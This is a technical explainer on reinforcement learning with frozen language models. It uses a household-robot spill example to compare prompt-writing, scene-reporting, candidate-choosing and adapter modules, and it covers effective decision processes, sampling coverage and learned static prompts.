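# Training modules before or after a frozen language model in a reinforcement-learning control loop

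## Reinforcement learning, frozen language models and the places a trainable module can go

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical score as feedback. A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers often use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They can also leave the weights unchanged, which makes it a *frozen model*, and train a smaller module connected to it. That module might write the model's instructions, describe a scene to it, choose among its suggestions, or feed numbers directly into its layers.

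### The loop

Suppose a household robot has to clean up a spill on the kitchen table. At each step, it receives a *state* s, such as a camera image and the position of its arm, and takes an *action* a, such as "go to the sink" or "pick up the sponge". The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical *reward* r, perhaps 1 when the table is dry and 0 at every other step. Training changes the robot's *policy* π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

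Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, set this out in the usual form, a Markov decision process. It has five ingredients: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The goal is a policy that makes the *return* as large as possible on average:

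G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 0.81 if the table is dry at the third step and about 0.39 if it is dry at the tenth, so drying it sooner gives a higher return. A *rollout* is one complete trial of the system, from input to reward.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes two difficulties with the reinforcement-learning loop. The reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the training method has to determine which steps contributed to it. Also, a policy that only repeats its best-known actions visits a small part of the environment and can settle on a mediocre solution, so it has to try other actions too.

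### Learning a value, or learning the policy

One family of methods learns a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. *Temporal-difference learning* improves the estimate one step at a time. In its best-known version, Q-learning, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that uses the reward just received. Once wiping has a high value, some of that value passes back to picking up the sponge, and later to walking to the sink. The robot then takes the action with the highest Q. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the standard textbook on these methods. A table can hold the estimates if there are only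 a few states, but a neural network replaces it when there are many.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. The estimator in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · Â. In words: make each action that the policy took more likely, or less, in proportion to its *advantage* Â, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Large updates can wreck a policy, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO to prevent them. PPO takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises

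min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

The clip removes any incentive to push the ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. PPO usually computes its advantages using a second network, the critic, which predicts the return.

For a language model the critic is expensive, typically as big as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without it. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input, scores each one, and uses the group as its own yardstick:

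Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the robot tries the same spill eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. The method keeps PPO's clipping and, usually, a penalty for drifting far from a reference model. The advantage comes entirely from comparison within the group, so practitioners often draw many more samples per prompt than with PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If all eight tries succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward supplies no gradient. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles this case by updating only on samples with nonzero advantage.

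### What a language model takes in and gives out

Software splits a language model's *prompt*, or input text, into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The last layer yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token. A trainable module could in principle work with the sampled text, the token probabilities, or the vectors inside the model.

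In practice the choice depends on who holds the weights. Companies mostly sell their strongest models through an API, a programming interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. Some APIs also report probabilities for the most likely tokens, or accept a *logit bias*, a number that the customer adds to a token's score. Vendors normally don't expose the model's internal vectors or its gradients, the derivatives that show which way to change each weight during training. Some adaptation is still possible with this limited access. The method in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses only rollouts to learn a single bias vector over the whole vocabulary, which it applies in every context, and it improves base models on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

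### Why leave the weights alone

Often the language model has to stay frozen because its users, such as customers of GPT-5, cannot change the weights. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) work around this by training a small open model to write advice for the large closed one.

Cost is a second reason. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) train 50 million parameters around a frozen model of 743 billion. The saving is easy to overstate, though, because the frozen model still has to run on every rollout. Asawa and colleagues calculate that a modest GRPO run with 200 examples, 20 epochs and groups of eight makes 32,000 calls to the frozen model, which would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier system. They trained their advisor with a cheaper model and then moved it to a more expensive one.

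The remaining reason to freeze the model is to keep its general skills. Further training on a narrow task can degrade a network's performance on others, which is known as catastrophic forgetting, and freezing the weights prevents this. Asawa and colleagues trained a pipeline for one benchmark, tested it on another and found no loss. However, an added module can still change how the system behaves. When Lee and colleagues trained their add-on with examples that left the reasoning blank and went straight to the answer, the combined system largely stopped reasoning, even though the language model's weights had not changed. Reinforcement learning on the add-on brought the reasoning back, so a badly trained module can suppress skills that the frozen model still has.

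According to *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), training the parts around a frozen model takes fewer resources than training the model itself, but the frozen model's abilities limit the result.

### Upstream and downstream

Each part of a control loop runs both before and after the others, so the terms *upstream* and *downstream* need a fixed starting point. The environment is the natural choice, since each step begins with its observation and ends with the action sent back to it. An *upstream module* is a trainable part whose output goes into the frozen model. A *downstream module* is a trainable part that receives the frozen model's output before anything reaches the environment. Under this convention, a module that describes the result of the robot's last action is upstream, even though it runs after that action, because its description goes into the model.

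The labels describe the path of information, not the path of the reward, which can train a module in either position. For the module, the frozen model is part of the environment, and the resulting decision problem, the *effective decision process*, can differ substantially from the robot's original one.

### One spill, five arrangements

**A policy that acts directly** is standard reinforcement learning, with no language model. A network maps the camera image to the robot's next skill, and PPO or Q-learning trains it on the reward for a dry table. Before training, nothing in the network connects sponges with spills. If the job takes four correct choices in a row from ten skills, random attempts succeed once in 10,000 on average, and until one does there is no reward to learn from. On the other hand, no outside model's mistakes can affect the robot's actions.

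**A module that writes the prompt.** Now a frozen model picks the skill, and a trainable module upstream writes its instructions, such as "Fetch the sponge from the left-hand drawer before you go to the table." The frozen model is the *task model*, and the trainable module is a *prompting policy*, whose actions are pieces of text. The robot carries out the task model's reply, and the reward for the dry table trains the prompting policy. Asawa and colleagues train an advisor this way, though on language and coding tasks, not robots. They update the advisor with GRPO, using the reward on the task model's final output, and need only API access to the task model.

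**A module that reports the scene.** A text-only model cannot detect that the cup is lying on its side. A *state translator* turns observations into text or features that another part can use. Here it turns the camera image into "cup on its side, brown liquid near the edge, sponge by the sink", and the frozen model plans what to do. Reinforcement learning trains the translator to choose which facts to mention. In software, this looks just like prompt writing, since both modules put text into the same prompt, but a state translator supplies facts and leaves the plan to the model. The distinction is not sharp, because a fact such as "There is a sponge in the left-hand drawer" is also a fairly strong hint about what to do.

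**A module that chooses among proposals.** The frozen model takes a description of the scene and proposes k actions, the *candidate set* C_k(s). For a spill, these might be picking up the sponge, fetching a towel and calling the owner. A downstream module scores each action with a Q-function, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. The language model supplies the common knowledge that sponges clean up spills, and the module adds what it has learned from experience with this robot in this kitchen, for instance that the gripper drops wet sponges. SayCan, a kitchen robot system by Ahn and colleagues, does something close to this by multiplying the language model's probability that a skill is useful by a learned probability that the skill will succeed. Training the module cannot make the robot choose the right action if that action is missing from the candidate set.

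**Trainable layers attached to the model's vectors.** An *adapter* is a small trainable network that maps vectors into or out of a frozen model. An upstream adapter converts camera features into vectors of the same length as the model's token vectors, and the model processes them as if they were words. A downstream adapter takes the model's final vectors and outputs a probability for each of the robot's skills. Both kinds need access to the model's vectors, which a text API does not give. Lee and colleagues built an upstream adapter that joins a frozen vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model. They trained the adapter first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems presented as images. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about pictures, the system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. This is good evidence that a small adapter can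 carry visual information into a very large frozen model, but not that the system could control a robot, since it was not tested on that task.

Real systems mix these placements. In RLPrompt, a method for learning prompts, the policy is a small frozen language model with one trainable layer on top, and it writes prompts for another frozen model.

### Where published classifications put them

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts 24 studies into three classes. In RL4LLM, reinforcement learning improves a language model's performance on a language task by changing its weights or improving its prompt. In LLM4RL, a language model helps to train a reinforcement-learning agent on a non-language task by supplying rewards, goals or part of the policy. In RL+LLM, the model and the agent learn separately and then plan together.

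Cao and colleagues identify four roles that a language model can play for a learning agent. As an *information processor*, it extracts features or translates language into a simpler form. As a *reward designer*, it scores behaviour or writes code to score it. As a *decision-maker*, it produces actions or narrows the agent's options. As a *generator*, it simulates the environment or explains the policy.

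Neither scheme has the position of the trainable module as its dividing line, so the match is loose:

| Arrangement | Access to the frozen model | Nearest class in Pternea and colleagues | Nearest role in Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct policy | No model present | Outside the tree | Outside the survey's roles |
| Prompt writing | Text in, text out | RL4LLM for a language task, LLM4RL for a control task | Decision-maker, with no place for the writer |
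| Scene reporting | Text in, text out | LLM4RL if the reporter learns with the model in the loop, otherwise RL+LLM | Decision-maker |
| Choosing among proposals | Text out, sometimes token probabilities | RL+LLM if the parts learn separately, otherwise closer to LLM4RL | Decision-maker (action candidates) |
| Attached layers | Internal vectors, and gradients for an input adapter trained by backpropagation | No clear class | Information processor if a policy reads the vectors, decision-maker if the model's text selects the action |

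The tree classifies systems by purpose, so it splits prompt writing between two classes. RLAdapter, for example, trains a small model to write prompts for a large frozen one, which then instructs an agent in a Minecraft-like game. Pternea and colleagues class it as LLM4RL rather than RL4LLM because the end task is not a language task. If the task were answering exam questions, much the same prompt-writing mechanism would fall under RL4LLM.

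Scene reporting falls on both sides of a different boundary, the one between RL+LLM and LLM4RL. In the Planner-Actor-Reporter system of Dasgupta and colleagues, a frozen language model plans, one agent acts, and another reports back. Pternea and colleagues discuss the basic version under RL+LLM and the variant that trains the reporter on the final reward under LLM4RL. The two versions connect the components in the same way and differ only in when training happens. This difference matters to someone building such a system, because a reporter that learns inside the loop can adapt to the planner's particular weaknesses.

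Of the four roles, decision-maker is too broad to show where the trainable part goes. It covers a language model that follows a learned prompt, one that plans from a learned report and one that proposes candidates, but the trainable part comes before the language model in the first two cases and after it in the third. The information-processor role also runs in the opposite direction from scene reporting. Cao and colleagues describe a language model that translates for the policy, whereas the robot's reporter translates for the language model. The reward-designer and generator roles match none of the five arrangements, because a model in those roles shapes the training signal or the training data and is outside the path from observation to action. A system can still include such a model, as when Lee and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether their system's answers were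 correct.

A newer scheme fits more closely because it classifies methods by what the training changes. Jiang and colleagues separate methods that adapt the agent (the central language model) from methods that adapt the tools around it. Their class T2, agent-supervised tool adaptation, covers methods that keep the agent fixed and train a tool to maximise the performance of the two together. Learned prompts and learned reports fit that objective well. The chooser fits less well because, in the T2 diagram, the tool's result goes back to the frozen agent, which produces the final output, while in the spill example the trainable module makes the final choice of what the robot does.

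## What the trainable module controls, compared with standard reinforcement learning

Before building any of these systems, a developer can specify what the trainable module observes, what counts as its action, what follows each action and what reward it receives. These specifications differ from those for a policy that acts directly, and they limit how well the finished system can perform.

### An upstream module acts by writing text

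Let P(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) the average reward for that action. In standard reinforcement learning, the policy picks the action a directly. A prompting policy instead picks a prompt p with probability π(p|s), and the frozen model M then picks an action with probability M(a|s, p).

To get the chance of ending up in s′ after prompt p, take each action the model might pick, multiply the chance that the model picks it by the chance that it leads to s′, and add up the results:

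P′(s′|s, p) = Σₐ M(a|s, p) P(s′|s, a)

The same averaging gives the reward:

r′(s, p) = Σₐ M(a|s, p) r(s, a)

These two formulas define the effective decision process. The states and the discount factor are still the robot's, but the actions are now pieces of text. Suppose the prompt "Start with the sponge" makes the model choose the sponge 90% of the time, and the gripper succeeds in picking up a sponge half the time. For the prompting policy, that prompt is an action that puts a sponge in the gripper 45% of the time, and its training data doesn't distinguish the model's failures from the gripper's.

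For this to be a Markov decision process, the model's choice must depend only on s and p. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke et al., 2023) notes that a language-model agent is stateless, because anything it carries over from earlier steps is text in its prompt. If the software keeps adding earlier turns to that prompt, those turns must count as part of s.

Retroformer trains a small model to revise a large model's prompt after failed attempts. Yao and colleagues write that because the large model is frozen, "it can be considered as part of the environment". They combine the frozen model and the environment's transition function into a new transition function that takes prompts instead of actions. This leaves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so the standard algorithms apply.

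The construction also works with frozen models other than language models. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) freezes a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a robot's movements, and trains a small network to pick the noise. The frozen policy always turns the same noise into the same movement, so the sum over actions has only one term. On some real robot tasks, the success rate rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 trials.

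### Why the gradient stops at the module

The probability of one step, from prompt to next state, is a product of three factors:

π_θ(p|s) · M(a|s, p) · P(s′|s, a)

Here θ stands for the module's weights. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of three terms, and only the first contains θ, so the derivatives of the other two are zero. This leaves the usual policy-gradient estimator, the average of ∇ log π_θ(p|s) · Â, with the prompt in place of the action. If the prompt is a string of tokens, log π_θ(p|s) is the sum of the log-probabilities that the module gave to each token.

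The trainer needs only samples from M, not its probabilities or derivatives, so a text API is enough. The code change is small. Asawa and colleagues modify one step of the environment so that it sends the advice to the black-box model and then scores the reply. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) splits the work the same way in robotics. PPO computes gradients only for a small upstream network, and the frozen policy runs only forward passes.

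The drawback of this convenience is that, without a gradient through M, the trainer has to try prompts and see which ones score well. That gradient would show which change to the prompt makes a good action more likely.

### A downstream module picks from a changing menu

A downstream module picks one action from the candidate set C_k(s), which the frozen model samples again at each step. The environment's transitions and rewards don't change, but the candidate set is smaller than the full set of actions and can differ each time the robot returns to the same state.

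Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, worked out the theory for this kind of problem. They had online advertising in mind, where the ads available for the same query change as campaigns run out of money. Their first step is to count the menu as part of the state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. This sounds hopeless in practice, since the number of possible menus is enormous. But the value of an action doesn't depend on what else was on the menu, so the best policy in each state is just a ranking: take the highest-ranked action available. They prove that Q-learning with sampled menus is sound, provided that the chance of each menu depends only on the current state. The values satisfy

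Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum is over next states s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ in C_k(s′), and E averages over the menus that might come up at s′. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this with a frozen language model supplying the menu.

The best action can depend on which actions will be available later. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an agent in the first of two states can choose Stay or Go, and either gives a reward of 0.5. Go leads to the second state, where Up gives 1 and Down gives 0, and both lead back to the first. If Up is always available, alternating between Go and Up averages 0.75 per step. If Up is available only with probability u, the average is (0.5 + u)/2, so Stay is better when u is below 0.5. An agent that computed its values as if every action were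 always available would still choose Go.

With a language model, u depends on how many samples the developer pays for. If the model proposes an action with probability q in one sample, then it misses that action in k independent samples with probability (1 − q)^k. The action is therefore on the menu with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

An action's *coverage* is the probability that at least one of the k samples includes it. If the model proposes Up with probability q = 0.04, five samples include it 18% of the time, so Go averages 0.34 per step and Stay is better. Seventeen samples include it just over half the time, which makes Go slightly better. The number of samples is therefore part of the decision problem, and a Q-function learned at one k can be wrong at another. Similarly, *Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) proves that Q-learning over random subsets of the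 actions converges to the best values for an agent limited to such subsets, not to those of the original problem.

For an action to appear on the menu 95% of the time, the number of samples k must be at least 14 if q is 0.2 and at least 299 if q is 0.01. If q is zero, the action never appears, however many samples are drawn.

The formula assumes independent samples. Separate calls with the same prompt meet that condition, but five suggestions in one reply do not, because each one depends on those before it. Using an average q in the formula is also a mistake. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a simple case where q is 0 for half of the queries and 1 for the other half. Two samples cover half of the queries, but the formula with the average q of 0.5 gives three quarters. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a mix of easy and hard problems can make the share of misses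 fall only as a power of the number of samples, n^(−α). Halving the misses then requires 2^(1/α) times as many samples, or four times as many when α is 0.5. The model may never solve some problems, however many samples it draws.

### Three prompts for one decision

Suppose the robot makes a single decision. Action A (pick up the sponge) is worth 1, action B (fetch a paper towel) is worth 0.4, and action C (call the owner) is worth 0. The prompting policy can choose among three prompts, which lead the frozen model to pick the actions with these probabilities:

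| | A | B | C | Expected reward, one sample | Expected reward, best of five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The one-sample column is r′ from the formula above. For prompt 2, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. A policy that acts directly can learn to pick A every time and get a reward of 1, but the prompting policy can't exceed 0.72, however long it trains. Mixing prompts doesn't help, since the reward for a mixture is an average of the rewards for its prompts.

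Here is one step of training. The policy keeps a score θ for each prompt and picks prompts with probabilities proportional to e^θ, the *softmax* rule. All the scores start at zero, so each prompt has probability 1/3, and the expected reward is (0.40 + 0.72 + 0.42)/3 = 0.513. The gradient for each score is the prompt's probability times the gap between its reward and that average:

- Prompt 1: 1/3 × (0.40 − 0.513) = −0.038
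- Prompt 2: 1/3 × (0.72 − 0.513) = +0.069
- Prompt 3: 1/3 × (0.42 − 0.513) = −0.031

With a step size of 1, the scores change by these amounts, the probabilities become about 32%, 36% and 32%, and the expected reward rises to 0.521. Further steps move the expected reward towards 0.72. The three average rewards are the only information about M that the calculation uses, and a trainer can estimate them by running the system.

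A direct policy that starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C has an initial expected reward of 0.467, less than the prompting policy's 0.513. So the frozen model gives training a head start but also limits the reward it can reach. The head start is small here because there are only three actions. If there were 50 and only one gave a reward of 1, with the rest giving 0, a uniform direct policy would start at 0.02.

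Now suppose a perfect chooser after the model sees five samples. Under prompt 1, A is among the five with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Nearly all of the remaining cases include at least one B, which adds 0.4 × 0.325, for a total of 0.80. Under prompt 2 the total is 0.99. The model's ability hasn't changed, but the system no longer has to accept the first sample.

Adding the chooser also reverses the ranking of prompts 1 and 3. Prompt 3 does slightly better than prompt 1 with one sample (0.42 against 0.40) but worse with five (0.65 against 0.80), because it makes the model settle on the mediocre action B. A chooser benefits from a prompt that sometimes produces the best action, even if the other suggestions are poor. A developer using both modules should therefore train the prompt with the chooser in place.

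Real choosers make mistakes, which *Foundations of the Scaling Law* models by multiplying coverage by the chance that the chooser picks a correct candidate when there is one. If that chance is 88%, the system gets at most 88% of its answers right, no matter how many samples it draws.

### How low the ceiling is

Part of the 0.72 limit comes from random sampling. *Temperature* controls how random a model's choices are, and at zero the model always gives its most likely next token. If each action in the example is one token, then at temperature zero prompt 2 produces A every time and the prompting policy can reach 1. Low temperature works against a chooser, however, because it makes the samples less varied. At zero the five samples are identical, so prompt 1 gives the chooser five copies of B.

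The rest of the limit depends on what prompts can make the model do. Control theorists call the set of outputs that some input can produce the *reachable set*. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues measured it for three language models in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts that would make a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's most likely next token. With prompts of ten tokens or fewer, they could produce the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time. Some of the tokens that the model had rated least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

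This suggests a very high upper limit, but a single token is much less than a useful plan. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by asking three small models for stories at set levels of formality, from 0 to 1, and telling each model after every attempt whether it had been too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach every level within five turns. With five examples, two could, starting from at least 90% of the conversation openings. Larger models did better, but even a 14-billion-parameter model without examples missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

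The two results are compatible because they cover different sets of prompts. Bhargava and colleagues allowed any string of tokens, including gibberish, and the best search methods for such strings use the model's gradients. Cheng and colleagues used requests written to a fixed template. A trained prompting policy falls somewhere in between. It can try wordings that no template contains, but over an API it can't use the model's gradients to find a strange four-token string. The best performance it can reach therefore depends on both the frozen model and the prompts that training can realistically find.

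Some actions that a frozen robot policy can produce in theory are almost unreachable in practice. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) studied frozen policies that reached for the same wrong object from nearly every noise sample. In one policy, a unit change in the noise moved the action by only about a thousandth of a unit in each dimension. Adding a small push at every stage of the computation that turns noise into movement worked better, raising success on a hard set of simulated tasks from 5.3% to 20.6%. They also prove that this steering multiplies the probability of each movement by a finite factor, so a movement with zero probability stays at zero.

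A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability, so exact zeros are rare unless the software samples only from the most likely tokens. But in practice, an action with q = 0.000001 is much the same as one with q = 0.

### Noise, exploration and cost

In the three-prompt example, a direct policy that picks A always gets a reward of 1, while a prompting policy that picks prompt 2 gets 1, 0.4 or 0, depending on what the model samples. If training compares each reward with the average of 0.513, the best prompt scores below average 40% of the time, and the update then makes it less likely. When the policy picks prompts uniformly, about 82% of the variation in reward comes from the model's sampling and only 18% from the choice of prompt. Prompts 1 and 3 differ by only 0.02 in average reward, so separating them by two standard errors would take around 1,700 runs of each.

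Yao and colleagues limit this problem by running the frozen model at low temperature. They score each piece of advice by the change in return from one attempt to the next, and attribute most of that change to the advice because little else varies. A downstream module has a different source of noise, because the set of actions it can choose from changes. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) derives policy gradients for random action sets and concludes that variance reduction matters more in this setting than in the standard problem.

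Exploration also changes. A robot with ten skills can try each of them in a few minutes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so a prompting policy has to start from a pretrained language model that already writes sensible text. But its attempts can then be too similar. If GRPO draws eight paraphrases of the same instruction, the differences in reward are mostly the frozen model's noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes that noise as large as a real signal would be, and the update favours whichever wording happened to score well. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) treats the start of training as a separate problem. Its prompting policy uses stored past attempts and written criticism from another model, as well as the numerical reward.

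The designs also differ in how much computation each decision takes, both during training and afterwards. A direct policy needs one pass through a small network. A prompting policy writes a prompt and waits for the frozen model's reply, and a chooser needs k proposals and a score for each. Using the frozen model can still be good value if it is cheap. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) trained a value function that steers a frozen model by dropping unpromising attempts midway and duplicating promising ones. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.673 with this method, for $0.06 per task. The larger GPT-5.1 scored 0.533 for $0.18 per task by making 15 attempts without steering and keeping the best. Both results assume that the system can make 15 full attempts and keep the one with the highest reward. A simulator allows this, but a robot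 dealing with a real spill gets only one attempt.

### When the provider changes the model

The effective decision process changes when the world changes, as in standard reinforcement learning, but it also changes when the company behind the API replaces its model. The formulas for P′ and r′ both include M, so replacing the model changes them even if the kitchen stays the same.

Suppose that after an update, prompt 2 gives the three actions probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and prompt 3 gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A policy that has learned to use prompt 2 every time drops from 0.72 to 0.54. Prompt 3 would now yield 0.78, but the policy no longer selects it. A chooser that picks among five actions sampled with prompt 2 drops only from 0.99 to 0.90, because its values for A, B and C are still correct. In a task with many steps, those values would also shift somewhat, since they depend on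 which actions the model will propose later.

Experiments that deliberately swap the language model are fairly encouraging. Yan and colleagues trained a Q-function on proposals from a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and then combined it with other models. With five proposals per step, success on familiar tasks was 62% with the original model, 77% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 35% with a 4-billion-parameter model that never succeeded alone. Prompting modules can transfer too, but the gain varies. Asawa and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to train an advisor for translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, and the advisor raised that model's score from 33.1 to 45.8. The same advisor raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, largely because GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge in the advice. In both studies the researchers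 knew about the swap and measured its effect, whereas a customer whose provider updates a model without notice would see only a change in the rewards.

### Training the language model itself

*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a language model can be part of the agent or part of the environment. A frozen task model is part of the environment, even though it picks the robot's actions. In GLAM, a method from *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023), the language model is the agent's policy, and training changes its weights.

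The test environment was BabyAI-Text, a grid world described to the agent in text, where the agent acts using six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". At each step, the prompt contains the goal, recent observations and the list of possible commands. The software computes the probability that the model gives to the words of each command, rather than having the model write a reply. A softmax then turns these numbers into a policy, which PPO adjusts by backpropagating gradients through the whole model.

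In the formulas, the prompt is now fixed and θ is inside M. The term log M(a|s, p) therefore stays in the gradient, and it is the only term that training changes. Suppose the model starts with prompt 1's probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. The first gradient raises A's score by 0.12, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged, because B's reward of 0.4 equals the average. Training can continue until the model picks A every time and earns 1. The software scores every command, so none is ever missing from the menu. This requires a pass through the language model for every command at every step, which is slow with six commands and much slower with 50.

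Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, which reached a success rate of 0.8 after 250,000 steps and 0.9 after about 600,000. A conventional text-game agent with about a million parameters was still below 0.2 after 1.5 million steps. However, the trained model depended on its training vocabulary. Its success fell by 87% when the researchers replaced the commands with synonyms. On a simple navigation task translated into French, it succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random moves.

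Training the weights doesn't always remove the frozen model's ceiling. Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and Hwang and colleagues start from a known result about that objective. Its ideal solution gives each trajectory (a full sequence of states) a probability proportional to

π(trajectory) · e^(reward/β)

where π is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. A trajectory that the original model would never produce has probability zero here as well. The same formula describes what their method approaches as it samples more attempts from the frozen model, so in principle sampling and penalised training lead to the same place. On SciWorld, their method with 25 attempts per task outscored published results for GRPO training of the same 3-billion-parameter model. The frozen system pays for this with 25 attempts every time it does a task, while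 the model trained with GRPO has already paid during training.

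## Training a model to write one reusable prompt for a task

The simplest trainable upstream module is needed only during training. It writes prompts, the task model runs with each one, and the developer keeps the best as a *static prompt*, which is reused for every input of the task. The developer can then delete the module, and each answer takes one call to the task model.

In the effective decision process, this module takes a single action, the prompt p, which then applies in every state. Training looks for the prompt with the highest average reward over the states s that come up:

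max over p of E[r′(s, p)]

A module that wrote a new prompt for each input could reach E[max over p of r′(s, p)], which is never lower than what the best reusable prompt can reach. The gap can be small, because a reusable prompt can contain conditions. For example, "Use the sponge for liquids and the dustpan for broken glass" covers two kinds of spill.

### Building a prompt token by token

*RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to write prompts of two or five tokens. The policy was distilGPT-2, a small frozen language model, with a small trainable network inserted before its output layer. The paper trained it with soft Q-learning, which treats the policy's next-token scores as Q-values and samples from their softmax, so the policy favors tokens with higher Q-values but sometimes picks others. The reward arrives only after the prompt is complete and the task model has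 answered.

For classification, the reward is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. Deng and colleagues multiplied this gap by a larger number when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, because a policy rewarded only for probability might find a prompt that makes the task model give every input the same label. Because some inputs are easier than others, they also adjusted the rewards for each input by subtracting the mean reward of the prompts tried on it and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO later did to compute its advantages. In their experiments on rewriting sentences in a different style, training easily collapsed without this step.

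With 16 labelled examples per class, the five-token prompts gave RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, an average accuracy of 75.8% on seven classification datasets. Prompts written by people averaged 68.6%, and fine-tuning the model's weights averaged 69.5%.

The best prompts were mostly gibberish. One prompt for changing the sentiment of a sentence was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When Deng and colleagues restricted the policy to fluent text, the score for preserving the sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. The gibberish prompts also worked on other language models, and they generally transferred better from small models to large ones than from large to small. Still, a developer can't tell from reading such a prompt why it works or when it might fail.

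### Starting from a model that can already write

Later methods use an instruction-following language model as the policy. *PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025) uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy receives a plain description of the task, reasons about how to improve it, and writes a new prompt. A frozen copy of the same model then uses the prompt to answer a random sample of training questions. For classification, the policy earns points when the answers are correct, when the labels are valid, and when its own output follows the required format. GRPO compares four prompts at each step.

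Every 100 steps, the software samples ten prompts from the policy, tests them on a validation set, and saves the best prompt found so far, which may come from an earlier policy than the final one. PRL averaged 82.1% on the seven classification datasets with this method, but only 79.5% when Batorski and colleagues chose from the final policy's prompts alone. EvoPrompt, a search method that mutates and combines prompts without training a policy, reached 81.1%, so PRL beat it on average only when using the saved prompts.

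The policy also began putting invented examples in its prompts, such as film reviews with labels, although the reward had no term for examples. Deleting the examples lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 66.8% on a dataset about telling opinions from facts, but lowered it by less than 1.5 points on three other datasets.

Batorski and colleagues also tested whether a stronger prompt-writing model would make training unnecessary. They sampled up to 100 prompts from a 72-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the best validation score. On the opinions dataset, performance levelled off well below that of the trained 7-billion-parameter policy, because nothing learned from earlier prompts affected later ones.

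### Searching with written criticism

A reward of 0 shows that an answer was wrong, but not why. TextGrad and GEPA have a language model read the failures and rewrite the prompt. Neither method changes any weights, so neither trains a policy.

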